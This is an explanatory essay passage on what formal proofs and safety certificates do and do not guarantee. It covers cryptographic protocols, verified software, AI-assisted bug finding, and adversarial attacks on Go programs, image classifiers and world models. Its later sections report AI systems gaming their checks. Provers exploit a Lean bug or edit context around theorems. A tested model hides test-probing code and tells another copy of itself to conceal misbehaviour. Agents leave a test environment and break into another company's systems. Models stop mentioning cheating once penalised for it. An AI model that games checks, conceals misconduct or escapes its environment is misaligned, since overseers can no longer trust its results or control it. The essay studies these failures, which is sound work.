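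Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found variants of the attack that bypassed those countermeasures. They then proposed better ones. They used what they had learned from the first weakness to find the next, which a natural hazard like the sea cannot do.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, gave the first formal argument that the patches against the KRACK attacks worked. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways, so the analysis had to cover the handshakes, a sleep mode and data encryption together. The model includes attackers who exploit repeated counters. The KRACK attacks succeed when there are no countermeasures, but the researchers proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret in this model.

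### Proofs before deployment

Cryptographers mostly analysed older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, after people were already using them. The designers of TLS 1.3, the current version, brought proofs in earlier. Several groups analysed the drafts before the Internet Engineering Task Force published the standard in 2018, and one found an attack on a proposed feature in time for the designers to change it. The designers also removed many old options, including the kind of encryption that the 2009 attack on SSH had exploited, so there was less for a proof's model to cover.

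In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the Selfie attack on TLS 1.3, in which an attacker tricks a device that shares a key with a partner into connecting to itself. The security proofs had assumed that each holder of a shared key was always the client or always the server, but the standard did not forbid a device from playing both roles. The attack affects only one way of using the protocol, and users can prevent it by fixing the roles or including the parties' identities.

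### How verified software has fared

Verified software has mostly done well in the parts that the proofs cover. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces preserves the behaviour of the source program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and several other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles them with each compiler and compares the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, they had found errors in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes, as kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts. Csmith does not learn from its failures, though, so this is better evidence about ordinary programs than about ones that an attacker has written to confuse the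 compiler.

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 a group in Australia completed a proof that seL4's C code, about 9,000 lines, behaves as its specification requires. The group later extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, so that users there no longer had to trust the compiler. The group states that the proofs assume the hardware works as described and the kernel's short pieces of assembly code and its startup code are correct. The proofs that programs cannot read each other's data do not cover leaks through timing. These stated limits exclude Spectre, which leaks data through timing, and Rowhammer, which exploits a hardware flaw to corrupt memory.

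DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of its test vehicles was an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. A red team, or group of hired attackers, had easily taken over an earlier version. Engineers then divided the software into partitions separated by the kernel. The red team started inside one partition, with more access than a real attacker could expect, but in several weeks could not break into the partitions that controlled the flight. That starting position made the test hard, but like the mock attacks on nuclear plants, it involved one team with limited time. It also tested only the separation between partitions, not everything aboard the helicopter.

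Mathematical security proofs take so much work that most verified programs depend on unverified code around them. The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that people still disagree considerably about how practical formal verification is.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to make them agree. In more than eight months of reviewing and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. They found none in the protocols, although they searched for these specifically. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.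 Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, has also found bugs in unverified implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, even though Raft has a formal specification.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. It also did not properly separate commands from their arguments, so a client could hide extra commands inside a single request. Ordinary faults such as lost packets and crashed servers could trigger nine of the shim bugs, and the other two depended on what a client sent. Verdi could also crash when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The code responsible had been generated from verified code, but the proof did not limit how much memory it could use.

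Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although its code did so. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable this behaviour, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard exactly-once execution as part of the property they were proving. But an application that relied on it would have had no guarantee of it.

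#### A dispute over "verified" cryptography

Users do not always know which code a proof covers. The company Cryspen verified many core parts of its cryptographic library, libcrux. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, which Symbolic Software disputes in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

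By June the auditors' count had risen to thirteen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint from Symbolic Software, places nine of them in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal without any attacker. The other four are in specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant and a false proof. Proving that code matches a specification does not show that the code is right if the specification contains a wrong constant.

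Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* had acknowledged that not all of libcrux was verified and that users also had to trust the verification tools, the compilers and any unverified code. Cryspen's claim and the auditors' findings are therefore easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests, since they disagree partly about whether a faulty specification counts as a bug in verified code. Another preprint, Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026), uses "verification facade" to mean verification that covers less than it appears to.

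### Where the bugs were

A small experiment with a verified compression program called lean-zip, described below, found two more bugs. Including those in the distributed systems and the cryptographic libraries, the total is 31.

| Software | Unverified code around the proof | Specifications, proofs and tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 11 | 5 | 16 |
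| Cryptographic libraries (Kobeissi) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 22 | 9 | 31 |

The totals depend on where each researcher looked, so they do not give a failure rate. But they are consistent with the attacks on SSH and Wi-Fi, which also bypassed what cryptographers had proved without contradicting it.

Proofs have also greatly reduced the amount of code in which an attacker can find bugs. The components with bugs in the three distributed systems typically had a few hundred lines, out of 20,000 to 54,000 in each system. Suppose a program has 50,000 lines and one exploitable bug in every 1,000. If engineers find and fix half of the 50 bugs, accidents become rarer, but an attacker can still use any of the other 25. If a proof covers all but 500 lines, only half a bug remains on average. Assuming that bugs occur independently, there is then a 61% chance that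 no exploitable bug remains.

That figure is optimistic if the code at the edge is worse than the rest. If those 500 lines have ten times as many bugs per line, the chance of a bug-free program falls below 1%. However, a few hundred lines can be tested thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for only the unverified components and detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems.

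### AI-assisted search

Searching software for vulnerabilities used to take scarce experts a long time, and AI systems have greatly reduced the effort. *SoK*, a preprint on AI systems in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that the number of public records of software vulnerabilities for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Among records where the age of the faulty code was known, severe bugs at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool, so the share that AI accounts for is unknown.

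Some of the evidence comes from companies reporting on their own systems. The AI security company AISLE reported in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that its system had found twelve flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that experts have examined for decades. Three dated from 1998 to 2000. When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it withheld details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found because they were still unpatched. Independent firms have since assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%.

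Results vary with the target. Mythos Preview analysed the 176,000 lines of curl, a program for transferring data, and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Only one was real, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. Curl's developers had already tested their code heavily, which may partly explain why so few were found.

AI systems let an attacker do more with a given budget, and they spread quickly. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, appeared four months after selected partners received Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Real attacks have not yet followed the same trend. Among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited soon after disclosure, the median delay before exploitation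 was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues cannot tell whether defenders have kept pace or attackers have not yet used these systems on a large scale.

#### A verified program under the same kind of search

In the lean-zip experiment, a Claude agent searched verified code for flaws. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs and detect crashes. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs, according to kirancodes.me.

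The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no proof covered. A 156-byte file labelled as containing an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code every Lean program relies on. When asked to read an extremely large amount of data, the runtime reserved a tiny piece of memory and then wrote past the end of it. The runtime is written in C++, and the proofs assume that it works.

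Some of the good result for the verified code comes from Lean itself, which, like other memory-safe languages, rules out most memory errors even in programs with no theorems about them. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that did no compression, and it does not cover a malicious file that lean-zip's compressor never produced. Other theorems cover more of the process, but fuzzing for crashes tests them only indirectly.

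Ordinary zlib, which has no such proofs, is a useful but imperfect comparison. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that tested it without human intervention. The model first found a real crash that almost no program could trigger in practice. It dismissed that crash under the strict rules it had been given and went on to find several more serious problems. The two tests used different models and methods, so we cannot attribute the difference in results to verification alone.

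AI systems can also use the reasoning behind proofs to find bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes a specification for each part of a program, stating what must be true before the part runs and what will be true afterwards. It then reasons about whether the code meets that specification. The system found 522 new bugs in several large programs, 339 of them in a C compiler called CCC. When the researchers simply asked a language model whether CCC's code met its specifications, it found only 57 bugs. The system's reasoning is not a machine-checked proof, so code that passes is not guaranteed to meet its specification.

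Defenders can use the same tools on their own code and, as lean-zip shows, can have AI agents write proofs. So far there is little evidence that this protects deployed software. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI-assisted formal verification as weak. It consists mainly of one vendor's report of proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries will not crash on inputs of limited size. They rate memory-safe languages as the best-supported defence, since Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. But none of the studies they reviewed tested any defence against an attacker that uses AI.

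## Do AI systems search out the gaps in their models and checks?

The Claude agent in the lean-zip experiment looked for flaws because the experimenter had told it to. AI systems have also exploited flaws that nobody asked them to look for, in simulators, software tests and the programs that check mathematical proofs. This usually happens because training or planning involves a search that keeps whatever scores highest, even when the high score comes from an error in the scoring.

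### An agent trained inside its own model

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters at the far end of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model, keeping the variations that survived longest, and tested it in the real game.

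Some controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the model from ever shooting. They could also move to make a fireball vanish after it had begun to form. These moves did not work in the real game. The controller received the model's internal state as an input, which made such errors easier to exploit.

The outcome depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are.

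| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the model but no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. Part of this gap came from ordinary inaccuracy, since at a temperature of 0.10 the model produced hardly any fireballs to dodge. With more randomness, the tricks stopped working reliably and the controllers had to learn to dodge. At 1.15, the controller comfortably passed 750, the score that counts as solving the game.

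The same method therefore failed completely or worked well depending on the temperature, and scores in the model favoured the wrong setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing in the real game. Later methods also penalise plans about which the model is uncertain. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Xiaoma Wang and colleagues, a policy trained on experience simulated by a world model can keep the model's biases even if it no longer uses the model after deployment.

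Simulators that people write by hand have the same problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects anecdotes from researchers who used simulated evolution. In one, a program evolved controllers to bring a landing aircraft gently to a stop. It found a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score. In other experiments, simulated creatures exploited errors in the physics calculation to move at impossible speeds. Researchers remembered these cases because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments where this didn't happen. The collection therefore shows that blind selection can find such errors, but not how often it does.

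### Proof checkers as a source of reward

A proof checker should be harder to fool than a simulator, because it accepts only steps that follow from fixed rules. Several developers have used the checker for the Lean language to train models to write proofs through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. In each training round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, 8,192 in all.

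Ren and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained one version with 671 billion parameters and another with 7 billion. They tested both on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a North American undergraduate competition. The large version solved 49. The small version solved 13 that the large one had not, and the researchers presented this as a skill that reinforcement learning had discovered. They noticed that the small version often used facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

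One of the printed example proofs concerns a square table with n rows, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and the rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then a × b is at most n. The model's proof rewrites a × b and n as cardinal numbers. It then tries to show that the first is at most the second, which is the whole problem, by using `apply?`, a command that makes Lean search its library for a suitable theorem. The orthogonality of the rows appears nowhere in the proof, and without that condition the claim is false, as a table full of 1s shows.

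Lean normally warns the user when a proof contains an unfinished step. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug could make `apply?` leave a step unfinished without triggering the warning (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). The bug occurred only when there was a mismatch between levels in Lean's type system. On Lean's community forum, Jason Rute pointed out that the cardinal numbers supplied that mismatch, and he asked DeepSeek to recheck all its claimed results (Lean Zulip, 2025). InfoQ (2025) reported similar concerns from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI.

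Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three DeepSeek proofs that relied on the bug, two of them on PutnamBench. According to later researchers, DeepSeek's report acknowledges that the small model exploited the bug. Nothing suggests that the model understood what it was doing. People ordinarily use the `apply?` command while writing proofs, so the model could have produced it by imitation. The reward would then have reinforced any habit that made Lean accept the result.

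#### How many of the accepted proofs were empty?

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems using plain sampling and guided search. In plain sampling, the model wrote many proofs for each problem. In guided search, a program divided each problem into steps, had the model attempt proofs along different lines, and directed more attempts to lines where Lean accepted more proofs. Vamshi and Yang then had Lean list the assumptions behind every accepted proof and rejected any that depended on an unfinished step.

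| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

At 128 attempts, guided search produced 19 empty solutions, compared with 8 from plain sampling. It also produced two and a half times as many valid solutions, so the audit rejected about the same share from each method. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search procedure, but they suggest that it could increase the number of empty proofs from a model that already produces them.

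Vamshi and Yang ran the same audit on two other theorem provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a version of Kimina-Prover, and found no such proofs. Even the DeepSeek model produced none that Lean accepted on two sets of physics problems or on MiniF2F, a set of mostly easier competition problems. They think the model did not know enough formal physics to set up the conditions that the bug requires.

Only one of the three provers used the loophole in this test, although it was open to all of them and their developers had all used feedback from a proof checker in training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' warning that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward" is therefore too strong.

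#### What a faulty reward does to training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, give the clearest measurement of this during training. They were training a prover for the Chinese company Meituan when, around the 80th step, the share of its proofs that passed rose sharply. Their checks confirmed that Lean accepted the proof and that the model had not changed the theorem. But the model could still edit everything around the theorem, such as helper definitions and commands, and it had learned to cheat by doing so.

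The researchers wrote a stricter check for these forms of cheating, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80. They then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Model | Passed the old checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the faulty reward, at step 100 | 999 (97.6%) | 286 (27.9%) |
| Trained with the repaired reward, at step 96 | 702 (68.6%) | 499 (48.7%) |

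Within about 20 steps of the surge, 71% of the proofs that passed the old checks under the faulty reward were fakes. The repair lowered the model's apparent success and raised its real success. Even after the repair, 203 of the model's 702 proofs failed the stricter check for fakes. That check looks for known kinds of cheating and may miss others, so at most 499 of the proofs were valid.

#### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

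Even a flawless proof checker checks only the statement it is given. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically tested 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as theorems with counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. Many of the problems appear in several versions, so dividing 398 by 10,000 does not give an error rate for the benchmarks.

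Contradictory assumptions are the most dangerous fault for a safety guarantee, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction. If a world model's assumptions contradicted each other, a verifier could correctly prove that any AI system meets any specification. A program searching for a proof might find one that uses the contradiction first, because such a proof is often the shortest. Engineers can guard against this by checking that at least one possible situation satisfies all the model's assumptions.

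Proof checkers still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem, which Lean displayed as checked. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the next release includes a patch. The company's researchers came across the flaw while trying out a new code review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. People had relied on Lean for years without noticing it, as they had with the flaw in the Wi-Fi handshake.

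### Cheating on software tasks

In June 2026 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

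| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its test set are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits.

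METR's evaluation was independent, but OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A single incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

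#### The rates that researchers have measured

METR reports that it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it gives no rate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an earlier METR report, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only about 0.7% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that o3 could read the code that scored it in the research tasks. As in the chemical plant, good information about how the checks respond made a large difference.

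Detected cheating is a lower bound, because some cases may go unnoticed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, avoids this problem by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that every pass is a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be misunderstandings, since a programmer who sees a test contradict the instructions could reasonably believe the test. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating considerably, and METR also believes that the wording of the task and the prompts influences how often a model cheats.

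These rates range from under 1% to three quarters and come from different models, tasks and definitions, so they cannot give a general figure for how often AI systems cheat. For one model, the rate varied more than fortyfold depending on the task.

Even rare cheating can matter on hard problems. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 1% of problems. If it also solves 10% honestly, cheating accounts for 1 in 11 of its passes. If the problems are harder and it solves only 0.1% honestly, cheating accounts for 10 in 11. DeepSeek's small model fits this pattern. It produced no empty proofs on the easier competition problems and many on PutnamBench, although its unfamiliarity with some subjects also played a part. Developers are likely to want safety proofs most for complicated systems, where an honest proof is hardest to find.

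#### Plain failure is more common

When AI systems fail a task, they have usually made an ordinary mistake rather than exploited a gap in a model or check. With guided search and 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's small model produced no proof that Lean accepted on 615 of the 659 PutnamBench problems, compared with 19 problems where the accepted proof was empty. After its reward was repaired, 30% of the LongCat model's proofs were invalid Lean code and passed no check. The language models described earlier, which left out parts of the situations they were asked to model, were also making ordinary mistakes.

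A proof that Lean rejects does no harm, because everybody can see that the guarantee is missing. Random mistakes in a world model resemble omissions in a flood calculation, and engineers can estimate how common they are by checking a sample. But empty proofs can pass Lean's check, so a sample of accepted proofs will reveal them only if somebody examines it by a different method, as Vamshi and Yang did.

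A low rate of detected cheating is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

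Training can produce such concealment. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for openly reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. This is why METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train its models against what they write in their reasoning. An improvement in measured honesty is therefore better evidence of honesty when the developer changed the reward, as with LongCat, than when the developer punished whatever its monitor caught.

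### The Go program that lost to a weaker player

KataGo, a computer program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned by playing against copies of itself, so it became strong in the positions that strong play leads to. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary had no access to KataGo's internal parameters, but it could query KataGo's evaluation of any position, which gave it plenty of feedback. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

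The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be superhuman. It steered the game until KataGo had built a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary did not win by playing better Go. An earlier version, which used a different trick, lost to human amateurs.

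People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs, although the researchers trained the adversary only against KataGo.

Games against ordinary opponents had shown almost no sign of this weakness. An estimate of KataGo's failure rate based on its games against strong players would have been accurate for those players but far too low for this adversary. An estimate of ε that engineers make from normal operation has the same limitation.

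#### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was already in use: KataGo's developers had added positions with rings of stones to its training. For the second, the researchers trained a version over several rounds, and in each round a new adversary attacked the program and the program then learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design.

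Some of these defences stopped the known attack. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each version, and these won 91% of games against the program with the extra positions, 81% against the one trained in rounds, and 78% against the one with the different network. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring.

De Havilland's broader repair to the Comet lasted because nothing was searching for the aircraft's next weak point. In Go, the repairs removed the known examples of the weakness, but the programs still misjudged rings in some form, and a new search found the weakness again.

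Go should be an easy case for the defender because its rules are exact, a computer can simulate it perfectly, and KataGo was already much stronger than its opponents. In some ways it is also easy for the attacker, who could play as many practice games as he liked against a frozen copy of KataGo. An operator who limits the number of tries, keeps the system private or watches for strange games would be better protected. But Pelrine's games show that an attack that takes a great deal of computing to discover can then be used with very little.

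### Guarantees for image classifiers

Programs that recognise objects in pictures have a related weakness. An attacker can often make the program give a wrong answer by changing a picture slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect. Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers broke them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a major conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to see which changes would help, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

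A robustness certificate avoids this contest within a limited range. It proves that no change smaller than a stated size, called the certificate's radius, can alter the program's answer for a particular picture, whatever method the attacker uses.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the neural network chooses most often. If the network chooses that answer for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no change can alter the answer if its size is less than

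R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and an attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If a share p of the cloud is on the right side, the centre is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the attacker has to move the cloud at least that far to put half of it on the wrong side. Any other boundary shape makes the attacker's task harder, so the bound covers every possible network.

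If σ is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies, the radius is about 1.16. At 90%, it is about 0.64. Nobody can calculate this share, p, exactly, so the program estimates a cautious lower limit from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, p is above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.9. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

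On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Each picture consisted of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of that size could alter one number by half its range, or all of them by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

Suppose somebody puts a sticker on the object that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the 7,500 numbers there by 0.3. The size of this change is about 26, or 52 times the radius, so the certificate gives no information about whether the answer will stay the same. The guarantee stops at the radius rather than weakening gradually with distance, and it includes no estimate of how likely larger changes are, since that depends on the attacker.

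Inside the radius, the certificates have done well. Researchers have found exceptions in some other certification methods, caused by computers rounding numbers, but these are errors in the implementation, not the theorem. Outside the radius, an attacker can even exploit the certificate. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein altered pictures in ways that were large by the formula but hard for people to notice, such as smooth shifts in colour. They chose changes that put the altered picture well inside the region of a wrong answer. The program gave that wrong answer with a strong certificate. The certificate was correct, because no small change to the altered picture would have changed the answer.

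#### When the safety check uses a world model

The same can happen when a robot uses a world model to check its actions. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes an unsafe action look certified. An attacker may be able to get an unsafe action approved without finding an error in the model's predictions. If he deceives the robot's distance sensor so that it misses a person in the robot's path, the model can correctly predict what would happen in an empty room, and the check will approve the movement.

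An attacker who can influence the training data can also create a gap instead of finding one. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker might add recordings in which an unsafe movement appears harmless when objects are in a rare arrangement. The model still predicts well in ordinary tests, because the arrangement almost never occurs in them, but it predicts wrongly when the attacker sets up that arrangement in the real world.

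So far this work describes possible attacks more than real ones. Liu and colleagues combine results from separate fields, including image recognition, video generation and automated driving, to work out what the same attacks would do to a world model. They do not establish how often attackers would succeed against a complete robot with several independent checks.

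## Is safety engineering or security engineering the better guide for AI guarantees?

KataGo's record against strong players was almost no help in predicting how it would perform against a program trained to beat it. Anyone who writes a guarantee for an AI system therefore has to decide whether to follow aircraft engineers, who predict failures from records and from their understanding of how parts behave, or cryptographers, who assume that somebody will find any weakness they leave.

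### Arguments for learning from security

The best-known advocate of the cryptographers' approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. His *AI safety mindset* recommends something close to what Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of asking how a thing could fail instead of how to make it work. While a bridge builder has to find a design that stands up, a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every possible attack, and the failure of all attacks so far does not prove that the next will fail.

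Yudkowsky offers this as a metaphor, and it needs a qualification, because a bridge also has to stand up under every load it is designed for. But engineers can usually work out which load is the worst, since a beam that carries 40 tonnes at its centre will also carry 30 there. Cryptographers cannot rank attacks in this way, so if a system survives one strong attack, that is weak evidence that it will survive a different one.

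Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimizer strains a design much as an attacker would, though he does not claim that a well-designed AI system would be an attacker. Designers who predict how a system will pursue an objective are implicitly claiming that no other available behaviour scores higher. Yudkowsky recalls a talk in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, later a co-author of the fireball experiment, suggested that an AI system meant to improve its compression of sensory data would do science and make art, because both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a device that encrypts a long stream of zeros, so that it looks random, and then reveals the key. The whole stream then compresses to almost nothing, which is a larger improvement than any scientific theory could offer.

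Some of the habits he recommends also exist outside security. He writes that if NASA's engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash whenever seven planets lined up, they would fix it even though the planets will not line up during the mission. NASA has no opponent, but the crash matters because it reveals a fault in the design.

Yudkowsky doubts that any defence could hold against an adversary far more intelligent than its designers, so his first line of defence is an AI system that does not want to cause harm. He also says nobody should build a system that searches for harmful options, even if they expect the search to find nothing. By that standard, a planner that keeps searching for ways around its limits is badly designed, even if a verifier blocks every attempt.

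Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, puts more trust in barriers. He argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every vulnerability. He would place a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world to block any action that lacks a valid proof.

If a system finds every vulnerability, as Omohundro predicts, it will also find the gaps in the model behind the proof, so his remedy needs a model with no gaps that matter. The evidence supports a weaker prediction. Searchers find many flaws, and find them faster with good feedback, but can miss some for decades, as they did in OpenSSL. If so, a proof that leaves less to search is useful even if its model is incomplete.

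### Arguments against the analogy with security

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argued that security is a poor model for training AI systems to have good values, because that task usually has no opponent. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. But the training process does not change its tendencies to defeat a training method, so a method that produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time is close to a solution.

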